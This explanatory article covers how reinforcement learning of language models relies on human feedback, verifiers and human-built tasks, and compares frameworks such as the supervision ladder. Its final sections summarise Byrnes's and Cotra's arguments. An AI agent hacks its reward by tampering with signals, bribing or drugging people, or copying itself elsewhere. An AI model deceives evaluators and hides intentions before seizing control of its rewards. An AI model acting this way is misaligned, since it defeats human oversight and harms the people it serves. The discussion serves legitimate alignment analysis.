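# How much AI training depends on human feedback and human-designed tasks, and what that means for oversight

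## How a model is trained by reward, and where people come in

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and a training program adjusts the model to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it after pretraining. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing.

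This kind of training needs a source of scores and a source of tasks, including the settings in which the model attempts them. In early work on language models, people provided most of both. Hired raters ranked the model's answers, and raters and customers wrote the questions. Programs and other models now do much of the scoring, and researchers have begun to let models generate tasks as well. This change matters for oversight, which here means people's ability to notice what training is producing and to correct or stop it.

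### One training step

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because mathematically it is a rule for choosing what to output next. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including any reasoning the model writes out and any actions it takes. The score for a rollout is its reward.

In each training step, the program draws a task from a collection. The policy produces several rollouts for it, which differ because the policy picks each next word partly at random. The reward source scores every rollout. An optimiser then makes a small change to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the words in higher-scoring rollouts become more probable and those in lower-scoring ones less probable.

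*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives figures for one such run, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model named R1-Zero. At each step, the policy attempted 32 questions 16 times each, producing 512 rollouts. A rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and that limit doubled later in the run. Over 10,400 steps, the policy made about 5.3 million attempts, far more than any team of raters could have read.

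In symbols, the aim of all this is to choose the parameters θ so as to

maximise 𝔼[ R(q, τ) ], where q ∼ Π and τ ∼ π_θ(· | q, E).

Here q is a task, Π is the distribution from which the program draws tasks, π_θ is the policy, τ is a rollout, E is the environment in which the policy produces it, and R is the reward. 𝔼 is the expected value, so the expression is the average reward over tasks and attempts. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general form that adds up rewards over many actions and can give later rewards less weight. With a single question and a single answer, it reduces to the expression above.

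People or machines can supply R, Π and E in this expression independently of one another. For example, a person may write a mathematics problem that a program marks, or a model may invent a programming exercise that runs in an environment human engineers built. Yang and colleagues use this separation to rank training methods on five levels by what people must still provide. The optimiser works the same way at every level because it receives only rollouts and their numerical scores.

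### Scoring attempts against one another

A reward on its own gives the optimiser little to work with. If the policy solves a problem every time, another success is no reason to change anything. The optimiser therefore compares each reward with a baseline. An older and still common algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates the baseline with a second model, typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses the average score of several attempts at the same question. Each attempt receives an "advantage":

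advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

Suppose the policy attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong attempt has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. The two right attempts together carry as much weight as the six wrong ones, but in the opposite direction. The optimiser applies an attempt's advantage to every token in it, so a right answer reached through muddled reasoning gets the same +1.73 as one reached through sound reasoning.

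If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from that question. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that the standard deviation of the rewards sets the strength of the GRPO update for a question. With k right answers in a group of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k)) ÷ G, which is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when the answers are all right or all wrong. For a problem that the policy solves one time in twenty, all eight attempts fail in about two groups out of three. Using recorded solve rates for about 215,000 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that the policy would learn nothing from 44 percent of groups of eight. The share would be different for another policy, because difficulty depends on the model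 attempting the problem.

As a policy improves, it begins to always solve problems that used to give mixed results, and those problems stop contributing to its training. A long training run therefore needs a large stock of problems graded by difficulty, or a steady source of new ones, and people or automated systems have to make them.

### Human comparisons and reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases its reward on people's judgments of what the model produced. Having people score every attempt would cost far too much, so a second model learns to predict their judgments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this method up to deep neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari video games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually within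 three to five seconds. The second model learned to predict reward from these choices, and its predictions were used to train the policy, the model that controlled the robot or played the game. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the policy's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

The predictor, now usually called a reward model, learns from people's comparisons to give each output a score. If two outputs have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is assumed to be e^r₁ ÷ (e^r₁ + e^r₂). Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, and a lead of one point means about 73 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The reward model can then score any number of new outputs without a person comparing them.

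OpenAI applied the method to general instruction-following. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting models, InstructGPT, and their three-stage training. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the pretrained model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for each prompt in a second set of 33,000. These rankings provided pairwise comparisons for training the reward model, with 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine outputs. In the third stage, the language model was trained by reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. So even in the best-known case of training on human feedback, the reward during reinforcement learning came from a model trained on people's rankings rather than directly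 from people.

A reward model predicts human judgments imperfectly, partly because people disagree with one another. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data with about 70 percent accuracy. The judgments used to train a reward model can also come from another model. For the helpfulness reward model described in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek had one of its earlier models compare each pair of answers four times, and kept 66,000 pairs on which the verdict was clear enough.

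### Checkable answers and verifiers

For some tasks, a program can check whether the result is right. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an openly published training recipe, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) compares the two objectives. In RLHF, the reward model gives a graded score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. In the simplest case, RLVR replaces that score with a function that returns 1 if y equals the known answer and 0 otherwise. In RLVR, the model being trained also usually writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

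The verifier is whatever decides whether an output counts as correct. In mathematics it may compare the final answer with a stored one, and in programming it may run the code against a suite of tests. It may also be a language model that compares the answer with a reference, which helps when a correct answer can take many forms. A verifier catches only the kinds of errors it checks for. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but Yang and colleagues note that this does not show that the statement faithfully translates the theorem somebody wanted to prove.

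RLVR became prominent in 2024 and 2025 with "reasoning models". R1-Zero is the clearest example, because DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of imitating worked answers and began reinforcement learning straight after pretraining. DeepSeek gave one reward for correct answers, checked by rule, and another for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required markers. It avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that they are prone to reward hacking, in which the model being trained earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

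People still had a part in the scoring, because each question came with a reference answer or a set of tests, and the program only applied them. Yang and colleagues note that every new task of this type still needs its own answer, test or comparable criterion, which is expensive to produce in expert fields.

Many requests have no answer to check against. Bhaskar and colleagues observed that models trained by RLVR on mathematics did poorly at ordinary conversation and creative writing. They kept the long reasoning but went back to scoring the final response with a reward model trained on human preferences. In 40 training runs on small models, this beat ordinary RLHF by three to seven points on chat benchmarks, though a judge model graded the responses. DeepSeek also returned to reward models for general requests when it built R1, the successor to R1-Zero. It used them only in the last 400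 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

### Environments

InstructGPT was trained in a very simple environment that presented a prompt, took one response, returned a reward and ended the episode. Much of the work of 2025 and 2026 trains agents, which are models that take many actions in sequence and receive the result of each before choosing the next. An agent's environment may be a code repository, a search engine, a computer desktop or a game. It has to keep track of its state, respond to actions and show the model part of what has changed.

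The environment can also supply the reward, but the reward can come from elsewhere. Yang and colleagues describe a method for training programming agents in which the policy submits a program, receives its results on a set of public tests, and revises the program. The reward depends on private tests that are hidden from the policy. Several agents that learn to use a search engine are instead rewarded for matching a stored answer, so searching provides experience but not the standard of success. For desktop tasks, one system has a vision-language model judge screenshots of the finished work. The system withholds the agent's own claim of success from the judge and gives a reward only if repeated judgments are unanimous. Each of these arrangements requires design work, usually by people, such as choosing the goals, writing the tests or deciding which changes on the screen count as success.

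### Feedback and oversight

The word "oversight" has covered two jobs since the early papers. Christiano and colleagues call the person who compares clips a "human overseer" and count the time spent comparing as human oversight. That person supplies a training signal, because each choice feeds the reward predictor, which in turn changes the policy. Oversight as defined earlier applies to the whole run. Someone examines what training has produced and then changes the reward, the tasks or the procedure, or stops the run.

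DeepSeek's researchers oversaw R1-Zero without using human feedback to train it. No person scored its answers, but the researchers read enough of its output to see that it was hard to follow and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning. For R1, they added several thousand examples of readable reasoning at the start of training and a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. Their tests showed that the language reward slightly lowered performance, but they kept it because people prefer text they can read.

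The 2017 contractors, by contrast, were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task and compared two-second clips of behaviour. The method worked even though they didn't understand the algorithm. Their answers shaped the policy, but the researchers made every decision about the training run.

In the InstructGPT work, Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF had made the model worse on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They reduced the damage by mixing some of the original pretraining back in. This hardly changed the contractors' preferences, which suggests that the researchers would have missed the problem if they had relied on that feedback alone.

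Still, scoring by hand ensures some oversight, because people have to read the outputs they rank. With an automatic verifier, people read an attempt only if they choose to. DeepSeek's researchers did look, and mixed languages are easy to spot in almost any sample. But if a fault appeared in only a few thousand of 5.3 million attempts, and those attempts all passed the automatic check, it could easily go unnoticed.

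## Frameworks that classify training by what people still provide

Developers can automate scoring and task-writing separately, so readers can't tell from phrases such as "trained on human feedback" or "self-taught" what people still provide. Researchers have proposed several more precise classifications. The supervision ladder, which Yang and colleagues published in August 2026, covers both scoring and tasks. Other schemes divide the same methods differently and conflict with the ladder on how to classify even well-known systems such as DeepSeek-R1.

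### The supervision ladder

Yang and colleagues classify training methods by where the feedback comes from (the reward axis) and who determines the tasks and environments (the experience axis).

In the training objective given earlier, the reward axis concerns R, and the experience axis concerns Π and E. On the lower three levels of the ladder, the program draws each task from a collection that people chose, q ∼ Π_H, and the policy attempts it in an environment that people built, E_H. At higher levels, a model writes the tasks, q ∼ Π_θ, so the collection of tasks changes as the policy changes. The environment may change too.

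At L0, "per-instance human supervision", a person supplies an answer, preference or judgment for every training instance. Mathematics problems with stored answers belong here, even when a program compares the model's answers with the stored ones, because each new problem needs its own stored answer.

At L1, "human-grounded evaluation", developers build people's criteria into an evaluator they can reuse on many attempts, such as a reward model, a rubric or a language model acting as judge. Baichuan M2, a medical model, is trained with simulated patients, and a rubric generator produces the criteria for scoring its replies. Yang and colleagues still count the reward as human-grounded, because medical records, conversations and rubric standards determine which replies score well.

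At L2, "reward beyond human evaluation", the reward comes mainly from the model's own confidence, agreement among its attempts, "available references", or what happens in the environment. People still supply most tasks and environments. In test-time reinforcement learning, for example, the model answers a question several times, and its most common answer is used in place of an answer key. If five of eight attempts give 12 and three give 15, the five receive a reward of 1 and the three receive 0, even if 12 is wrong.

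At L3, "experience beyond human design", models or automatic procedures generate, find, select or reorganise tasks, curricula and environments during learning. People set the broad goals, constraints and starting conditions. In Agent World Model, a 2026 system, for example, language models turn compact descriptions into databases, tools, tasks and success criteria for an agent to practise with, and an automatic process corrects any parts that fail.

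At L4, "autonomous co-evolution", rewards, experience and policy adapt to one another in a lasting loop, while people concentrate on intent, safety constraints and independent oversight. Yang and colleagues present this level as an ideal. The nearest existing systems couple only some of the parts. CURE, for instance, trains program writing and unit-test writing together. The programs expose weak tests, and stronger tests give better feedback on the next programs, but the software that runs both stays fixed. Yang and colleagues conclude that neither CURE nor three comparable systems close the whole loop.

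### Five systems on the two axes

Keeping the two axes separate gives a grid. The table below places five systems in it, some in more than one cell because they use more than one kind of reward.

| Source of the scoring standard | People supply tasks and environment | Tasks or opponents change during training, environment fixed | Tasks and environment both generated during training |
|---|---|---|---|
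| L0: a human judgment or answer for each instance | Standard RLHF (comparisons); DeepSeek-R1 (checked answers) | none of the five | none of the five |
| L1: human criteria in a reusable evaluator | Standard RLHF (reward model); Constitutional AI; DeepSeek-R1 (reward models for general requests) | none of the five | none of the five |
| L2: the model's own outputs, references or environment outcomes | none of the five | Absolute Zero; AlphaZero | none of the five |

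Standard RLHF appears in two rows because people's comparisons are L0 supervision and the reward model trained on them is an L1 evaluator. People also supply the prompts and usually some example answers.

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model uses a written list of principles to compare answers, and a reward model learns from those comparisons. People still write the principles and the instructions for applying them, and choose the training prompts, but they no longer make the comparisons. Yang and colleagues do not give Constitutional AI its own level. It belongs at L1 because they discuss reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the general name for this approach, among the human-grounded evaluators.

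For DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training, people supplied questions with reference answers or tests, and the rules for checking responses against them. Yang and colleagues use this training as one of their main examples of L0. Later training used reward models for general requests, which fits the L1 criterion.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Absolute Zero* to have trained a language model with no data at all. The model both invents programming puzzles and solves them. To invent a puzzle, it writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to obtain the output. To solve a puzzle, the same model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. Python checks the result, so nobody has to write a question or an answer.

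The researchers did supply the three types of puzzle, the prompts for inventing and solving each type, and Python. They wrote the reward rules, which favour puzzles that the model solves only sometimes and deduct points for badly formatted answers. They barred programs that used certain system packages and ran each program twice to exclude any whose output varied. They also started from pretrained models, mainly Qwen2.5 models. The only example puzzle they provided was a program that returns its input, and they note that training could have started without it.

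AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. People supplied the rules of each game, a simulator that applied them exactly, and the design of the learning and search procedures, but no human games to imitate. The rules determine the result of every game, and the opponent improves as the policy does. Yang and colleagues do not classify AlphaZero, but it fits their classification of SPIRAL, which trains a language model by self-play in two-player games. They count the game result as an environment outcome and the changing opponent as an adaptive curriculum in a fixed environment.

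### Problems with a single ladder

A level on the ladder reflects what people have to keep supplying while training runs. Yang and colleagues state that this is separate from how much human knowledge the system began with. Absolute Zero and AlphaZero share a cell in the table, yet AlphaZero began from random play, whereas Absolute Zero began from a model already trained on a very large body of text and code. The starting model affects the outcome. Zhao and colleagues obtained different results in mathematics from the general version of Qwen2.5 and the version specialised in code.

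According to Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in a formal language, was first exposed to about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had created over many years. Its reinforcement learning then generated 100 million more. Someone who looked only at the reinforcement learning would see a formal checker supplying the rewards and miss the human proofs.

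The labels "Human-free Reward" and "Human-free Experience" in Yang and colleagues' figure make this mistake easier. The researchers use them for brevity and clarify in the caption that neither means a complete absence of human influence.

The treatment of stored answers is harder to defend. An automatic check against a human-written answer counts as L0, but L2 includes rewards from "available references", and a human-written answer is a reference. One L2 method, VeriFree, shows how thin the difference can be. Suppose the policy has written some reasoning z about a question q whose stored answer is y\*. The usual check lets the policy write an answer y and gives a reward of 1 if it matches. VeriFree instead takes the probability that the policy assigns to the stored answer after that reasoning, and uses this probability as the reward. If only one wording of the answer counts as correct, the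 two rewards have the same average:

𝔼[ 1(y = y\*) ] = π_θ(y\* | q, z), where y ∼ π_θ(· | q, z).

If the policy would reach the stored answer 30 percent of the time after this reasoning, the usual check gives a reward of 1 in about three attempts out of ten and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. VeriFree's reward is less noisy, but people supply the same question and answer in both cases. The ladder still puts the usual check at L0 and VeriFree at L2.

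Programming tests raise a similar problem. Yang and colleagues list a test suite written for a particular task under L0, but give running a program against a test suite as the clearest example of an environment-grounded reward at L2.

Their explanation is that evidence differs in how far developers can reuse it. A separate answer for every task, they write, "remains close to per-instance supervision", whereas the fixed rules of an environment can score many new attempts. This distinction is sensible, but the names of the levels do not reflect it. A more direct test is how much human work one more task would require. A new textbook problem needs its own answer, while a new theorem for a formal checker needs a faithful formal statement but no human-written proof. Adding a puzzle in Absolute Zero takes no human work.

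The boundary between L1 and L2 is similarly unclear when a model judges its own answers. Many such methods begin with labelled examples from people, or rely on prompts and judging formats that people wrote. Yang and colleagues treat them as boundary cases whose level depends on what still anchors the model's judgments.

A single ladder also leaves some combinations of reward source and experience without a level. Three kinds of reward source and two kinds of experience (supplied or generated) make six combinations. The ladder has a level for each reward source with supplied experience, but only L3 for generated experience. The L3 criterion does not mention rewards, but because L3 is above L2, readers will naturally assume that L3 training no longer uses human scoring.

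Human feedback can remain even when a model writes the training tasks. For example, a company could let a model write programming tasks and pay engineers to rank the solutions. This training would be L0 if classified by its rewards, but close to L3 if classified by its experience. SCOPE, a system for open-ended questions, is a partial example of this mismatch. A model writes questions based on documents, and a frozen copy of the original model writes the marking criteria and grades the answers. A language-model judge of this kind would normally be classified as L1.

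These combinations matter for oversight. Engineers who rank solutions to machine-made tasks also read the tasks, so they have a chance to notice if the tasks become strange. A single level number does not show whether anyone reads the tasks.

In the same paper, Yang and colleagues include a table of methods that is more informative than assigning each method a single level. The table has separate columns for the reward, the environment and the tasks, showing whether the training loop supplies each one. For example, it lists POET, a 2019 system that evolves populations of agents and environments together, as having generated environments and tasks but an externally specified reward.

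Absolute Zero is difficult to place even on the experience axis. Yang and colleagues discuss it as a source of L2 rewards, as a method that generates tasks in a fixed environment, and as an example of partial co-evolution. Their short definition of L3 could include it, because its stock of tasks changes during learning. Their longer discussion requires L3 to have a continuing supply of both tasks and the settings needed to carry them out, and they call a loop that depends on a fixed Python interpreter a boundary case. Whether Absolute Zero counts as L3 is therefore too uncertain to support strong conclusions.

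They acknowledge most of this. The ladder classifies sources of supervision rather than whole training pipelines, and its levels are not mutually exclusive. Methods often fall between levels because rewards, tasks and environments are automated at different times. A higher level does not mean that a system is more capable, reliable or aligned. The paper's subtitle is "A Path toward Superintelligence", but its conclusion states that moving up the ladder will not inevitably produce superintelligence.

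### Other ways of dividing the methods

Silver and Sutton classify periods in the history of AI. In their "era of simulation", programs such as AlphaZero mastered closed problems with precisely defined rewards. In the "era of human data", developers trained language models on human writing and then on people's examples and preferences. These models were far more general, but in Silver and Sutton's view they lacked the earlier programs' ability to discover knowledge for themselves. In the "era of experience", which Silver and Sutton thought might already have started, most training data will come from agents interacting with their environments.

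Silver and Sutton's eras describe where most of the field's effort goes, and their chart shows the share of effort and computation devoted to reinforcement learning, so the eras are a poor guide to any single system. Absolute Zero uses a closed environment with an exact reward, like the programs of the era of simulation, but it starts from a language model trained on human data. Silver and Sutton treat DeepSeek's work on reasoning as a sign of the move towards experience, although it depended on questions with known answers.

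Silver and Sutton draw two distinctions that the ladder lacks. The first is between simulators and the open world, where there are many goals and rewards are hard to define. The second is between judging an action in advance and measuring its consequences. If an assistant suggests a cake recipe, an expert could read the recipe and grade it, which Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement. Or someone could bake the cake, eat it and report whether it was good, which they call a grounded reward because it measures what the recipe led to.

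On the ladder, both cases would be L0 if the person gave the reward directly each time. Silver and Sutton put them on opposite sides of their main divide, and they treat the person who eats the cake as part of the agent's environment. In a footnote, they add that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience but its experience includes people. So "learning from experience" can involve a lot of human feedback.

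*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, differs most sharply from the ladder. It divides reward sources into human and automated feedback. Automated feedback comes from five sources: the model's judgment of its own output, other trained models, predefined rules, stores of knowledge such as Wikipedia, and tools such as compilers. Wu puts DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rules under automated feedback, whereas Yang and colleagues put the same rules at L0. Wu also classifies Constitutional AI as automated because a model makes the comparisons, but it is human-grounded on the ladder because people wrote the criteria.

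Both descriptions of DeepSeek-R1 are accurate. A program did the scoring, using a standard that came with each question. Wu's division helps predict whether scoring will be cheap and fast. It is less helpful for finding where people influenced the result, partly because Wu applies it inconsistently. In RLHF a reward model produces the scores during training, yet Wu calls this human feedback because people made the original comparisons. By the same reasoning, the answers supplied with DeepSeek-R1's questions should also count as a human contribution. The survey also has little on who makes the tasks, since its subject is rewards.

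Another survey, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), grades automation by two kinds of outside input, data (prompts and answers) and auxiliary models (such as teachers, reward models and verifiers). A second model counts as outside help even when no person takes part. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, ask whether the second model encodes human criteria. If a developer replaces human raters with a stronger in-house model, people do less work, but the model being trained is still not improving on its own. The two schemes measure different things, but it is easy to switch between them in a press release.

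These classifications largely treat human feedback as a single category, while *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes types of feedback. It surveys 141 papers from 2008 to 2024 and describes feedback along nine dimensions: intent, expression form, engagement, target relation, content level, target actuality, temporal granularity, choice set size and exclusivity. Some dimensions concern the person giving the feedback, some the interface, and some the model that learns from it.

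One of their running examples is a household robot in a new home, whose owner might show it where things belong or comment on what it has just done. They consider choosing the better of two outputs, the usual form of feedback for language models, a very limited way to communicate with a system. The ladder would put a demonstration, a written correction and a click on one of two answers all at L0, provided that a person supplied one for each instance, even though only the correction can explain what is wrong with an output. A developer could therefore make human feedback much less informative without changing the amount of feedback or the level.

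Metz and colleagues leave automated feedback out of their scheme, so the scheme cannot be used to track how people are withdrawing from training. It is more useful for deciding what the remaining people should be able to express in their feedback.

In 2019, Jeff Clune proposed "AI-generating algorithms", which would automate the design of neural-network architectures, the design of learning algorithms, and the generation of environments to learn in. This made automatic environment generation a research aim in its own right, well before developers of language models began to run short of suitable environments. POET, from the same year, is an early attempt to do this.

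Clune's proposal also highlights the design of the network and the learning algorithm, which the ladder largely leaves out. People may still do this design work at any level from L0 to L3, and whether they do does not affect the level. Yang and colleagues touch on the subject when they discuss L4, where they describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of programming agents that modify their own code. Its main novelty is that the agent itself changes automatically, and the ladder has no axis for this.

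### Questions to ask when a method needs "no human data"

The phrase can be true of one part of training and misleading about the rest. These questions help establish what a particular claim covers.

- **What does the claim exclude?** In DeepSeek's R1-Zero, "zero" means that the model did not first imitate worked answers, although it still trained on supplied questions and answers. In Absolute Zero, it means that nobody supplied the questions and answers either. Neither use of the word excludes pretraining data or a human-built environment.

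- **What had the model already learned?** A run that starts from random play and one that starts from a pretrained language model may need equally little human input from then on. They provide very different evidence about what a system can learn without people.

- **What makes an answer correct?** The standard may be a stored answer, a majority vote, a judge model or the result of running a program. It is worth following it back to its source, and asking what a person would have to do before the model could train on one more task.

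- **Who limited the tasks?** Zhao and colleagues let their model invent puzzles freely, but only within three types. They admitted only programs that give the same output every time, because programs with random outputs are difficult to check automatically. A model can learn only from the tasks that such rules let through.

- **Who decided that training had worked?** Zhao and colleagues used no human-written problems as training tasks, but they measured progress on mathematics competitions and programming tests that people had written. A method may need no human data for learning and still need it to show that anything useful was learned.

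- **Did anyone read what the model produced?** When Zhao and colleagues trained a version based on Meta's Llama 3.1, they noticed that it occasionally wrote worrying passages in its reasoning. Python was checking its answers, and that check would not have picked them up.

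## What theory says about removing people from scoring and task design

We can know who supplies the scores and tasks for a training run without knowing whether the result would be better or worse if someone else supplied them. Some researchers think that human scorers hold models back, and others think that human scoring teaches models to deceive the scorers. Researchers have also studied mathematically what happens when a policy pursues any score that differs from what people want, regardless of who assigns it.

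This kind of reasoning can show that a failure is possible, and sometimes which way a change in training pushes a model. The failure's size and frequency depend on the particular model, task and scorer, so only experiments can measure them.

### A ceiling on human judgment

Silver and Sutton object to human prejudgement, in which people grade an action before seeing its results, because it teaches the policy to produce work that experts approve of in advance. If a better approach looks wrong to the experts, it gets a low score, and training makes it rarer. They argue that this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on the agent's performance.

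They illustrate this with the history of ideas. A system trained on the reasoning and expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem as the work of spirits living in things, and one trained on those of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and in their view an agent has to be able to do the same.

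This ceiling depends on what scorers can recognise, which is often far more than they can do themselves. For example, the contractors who taught Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot to do a backflip did not need to know how to control it. The ceiling matters most when scorers can't tell good work from bad, or when the value of a decision becomes clear only much later.

Silver and Sutton would replace these advance judgments with grounded rewards, based on results. A language tutor could earn reward from the student's exam results, and a system that designs materials could earn it from measured tensile strength. A single measurement would make a poor goal for a general assistant, so they sketch a reward that combines several. A neural network would take in the agent's dealings with the user and the environment, and output one number. In a simplified form, the reward is

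r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where each s is a measured signal and each w is its weight. For a user who asks to get fitter, the signals might be heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The agent learns to maximise r, while a second process adjusts the weights according to how satisfied the user is. People would no longer grade individual attempts, but a small amount of their feedback would still steer a large amount of automatic learning.

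They expect this to bring risks, because agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that no longer reason in human ways may be harder to interpret. But they also claim safety benefits. An agent that learns from experience could notice that its behaviour distresses people and change it. People could gradually correct a badly chosen reward, so that an agent told to make paperclips would get a different reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. And where progress depends on physical trials, as in drug development, the time those trials take would slow it down. They add that none of this guarantees perfect alignment.

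### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, agrees in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that future agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning from experience. But he denies that anyone yet knows how to control the goals such agents will have.

Byrnes starts with the reward signals. If a wearable tracker counts the user's steps, the agent can raise the count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. It can raise an exam score by bribing or threatening the examiner, and hours of sleep by drugging the user. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward does not solve the problem, because the agent can force the user to report being more satisfied. Byrnes calls this specification gaming, another name for reward hacking.

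An agent can also acquire the wrong goals from a good reward. Byrnes considers agents that choose between plans using a value function, a learned estimate of future reward. Training brings this estimate close to the real reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ in new ones. The reward that follows a bad plan corrects the estimate only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the plan was to copy itself to an outside computer or rewrite the reward function. Byrnes compares this with people who avoid an addictive drug because they foresee the addiction, even though their brains would reward them for taking it.

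Developers already deal with such problems by trial and error, the same gradual correction that Silver and Sutton count on. When an agent in a boat-racing game earned points by spinning in circles, developers could switch it off, change the reward or the course, and train it again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time. He thinks it will fail once an agent plans well enough to treat the developers' intervention as an obstacle, because the agent will then hide its intentions or put itself out of their reach.

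Byrnes thinks today's language models often behave decently because pretraining teaches them to reproduce what people write, and he accepts their apparent kindness as some evidence about what they are like. An agent that learns mainly from experience lacks this source of decent behavior. It can learn a great deal about what people want and fear without wanting to help them.

In his last step, he takes the proposal to be a process that sets the adjustable weights on perhaps 100 signals, though he warns that he may have misread it. He argues that a cleverer way of choosing the weights does not help if every setting would lead a powerful agent to do something dangerous.

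Much of the argument depends on that "if", and Byrnes supports it with examples. He asks readers to write down a reward function and offers to say how an agent could exploit it. His examples weaken the case for the signals that Silver and Sutton list, but they do not prove that every reward function fails, and he believes a good one probably exists. He also cannot say how capable an agent must be before trial and error stops working. Below that level, both sides expect correction to succeed, so years of well-behaved products would not settle the dispute.

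A commenter on the post argued that reward hacking would make agents less capable as well as dangerous. Research agents that learned to write papers that only looked good would be of little use, so companies would have to solve the problem to make progress. Byrnes replied that a developer could withhold the reward until the work had clearly succeeded, for example until the money was in the bank. He thought this would be enough to make agents profitable, at least until they could seize control of the reward. It would not be enough for alignment research, where experts have disagreed for years and can be convinced by wrong arguments. In his example, a person still does the scoring, now by judging results, and still has trouble when results are hard to judge.

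In a later post, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes attributes part of the difficulty to reward functions being written in code instead of ordinary language. This is only partly true of current training, since a language-model judge applies criteria that people wrote in words, and the neural network in Silver and Sutton's sketch might do so too. In the earlier post, Byrnes answers that a learned component inside the reward changes how an agent can exploit it but does not prevent exploitation.

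### Human feedback and the "training game"

While Silver and Sutton worry about scorers who reject good work, Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures*, worries about scorers who accept bad work. She imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex by "human feedback on diverse tasks". Alex first learns to predict text and video and to imitate people using computers. It then goes through reinforcement learning on many tasks, including mathematics, games, software and business advice. People's judgments are central to its reward, though some of it comes from automatic measures such as game scores.

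Cotra assumes that Magma builds the most powerful model it can without pausing, that this training method is enough to produce a model that can do scientific research by itself, and that Magma takes only basic and obvious safety measures. If all three assumptions hold, she thinks an AI takeover is more likely than not. She adopts the first and third as a starting point for discussion and does not claim they are true. She considers the scenario very unlikely to happen in exactly this form.

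From these assumptions, she argues that Alex would come to understand its own training, including what its evaluators know, like and overlook. Evaluators make systematic mistakes, and when they do, an answer that fits their beliefs earns more than a true one. A model trained on astronomy by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, for example, would have earned more for agreeing with the Church than for being right. If evaluators are wrong about one question in a hundred, an honest model gets full marks on 99, while a model that tells them what they believe gets full marks on all 100. Cotra calls the second strategy "playing the training game", and it covers much more than lying. Alex might, for instance, make a supply chain visibly run smoothly from day to day while leaving it fragile in a rare crisis, a weakness people don't notice.

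Magma could hire more careful evaluators, penalise the lies it discovers, and set up situations that tempt Alex to misbehave. Cotra expects such measures to remove most of the bad behaviour that people can see. But they change which deceptions raise Alex's reward without making honesty earn more reward than deception. Even if Magma eliminated every situation in which deceiving evaluators raised the reward, honesty would only earn as much as deception.

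The danger comes after release, when many copies of Alex do research faster than people can follow and evaluators have to rely on rough signs such as rising profits. At some point, Alex could gain more reward by taking control of the rewards, or of the people who give them, than by continuing to earn those people's approval. If Alex has learned to pursue a goal other than reward, human control probably obstructs that goal too. Penalising a failed attempt to take control would teach Alex to wait for a better opportunity.

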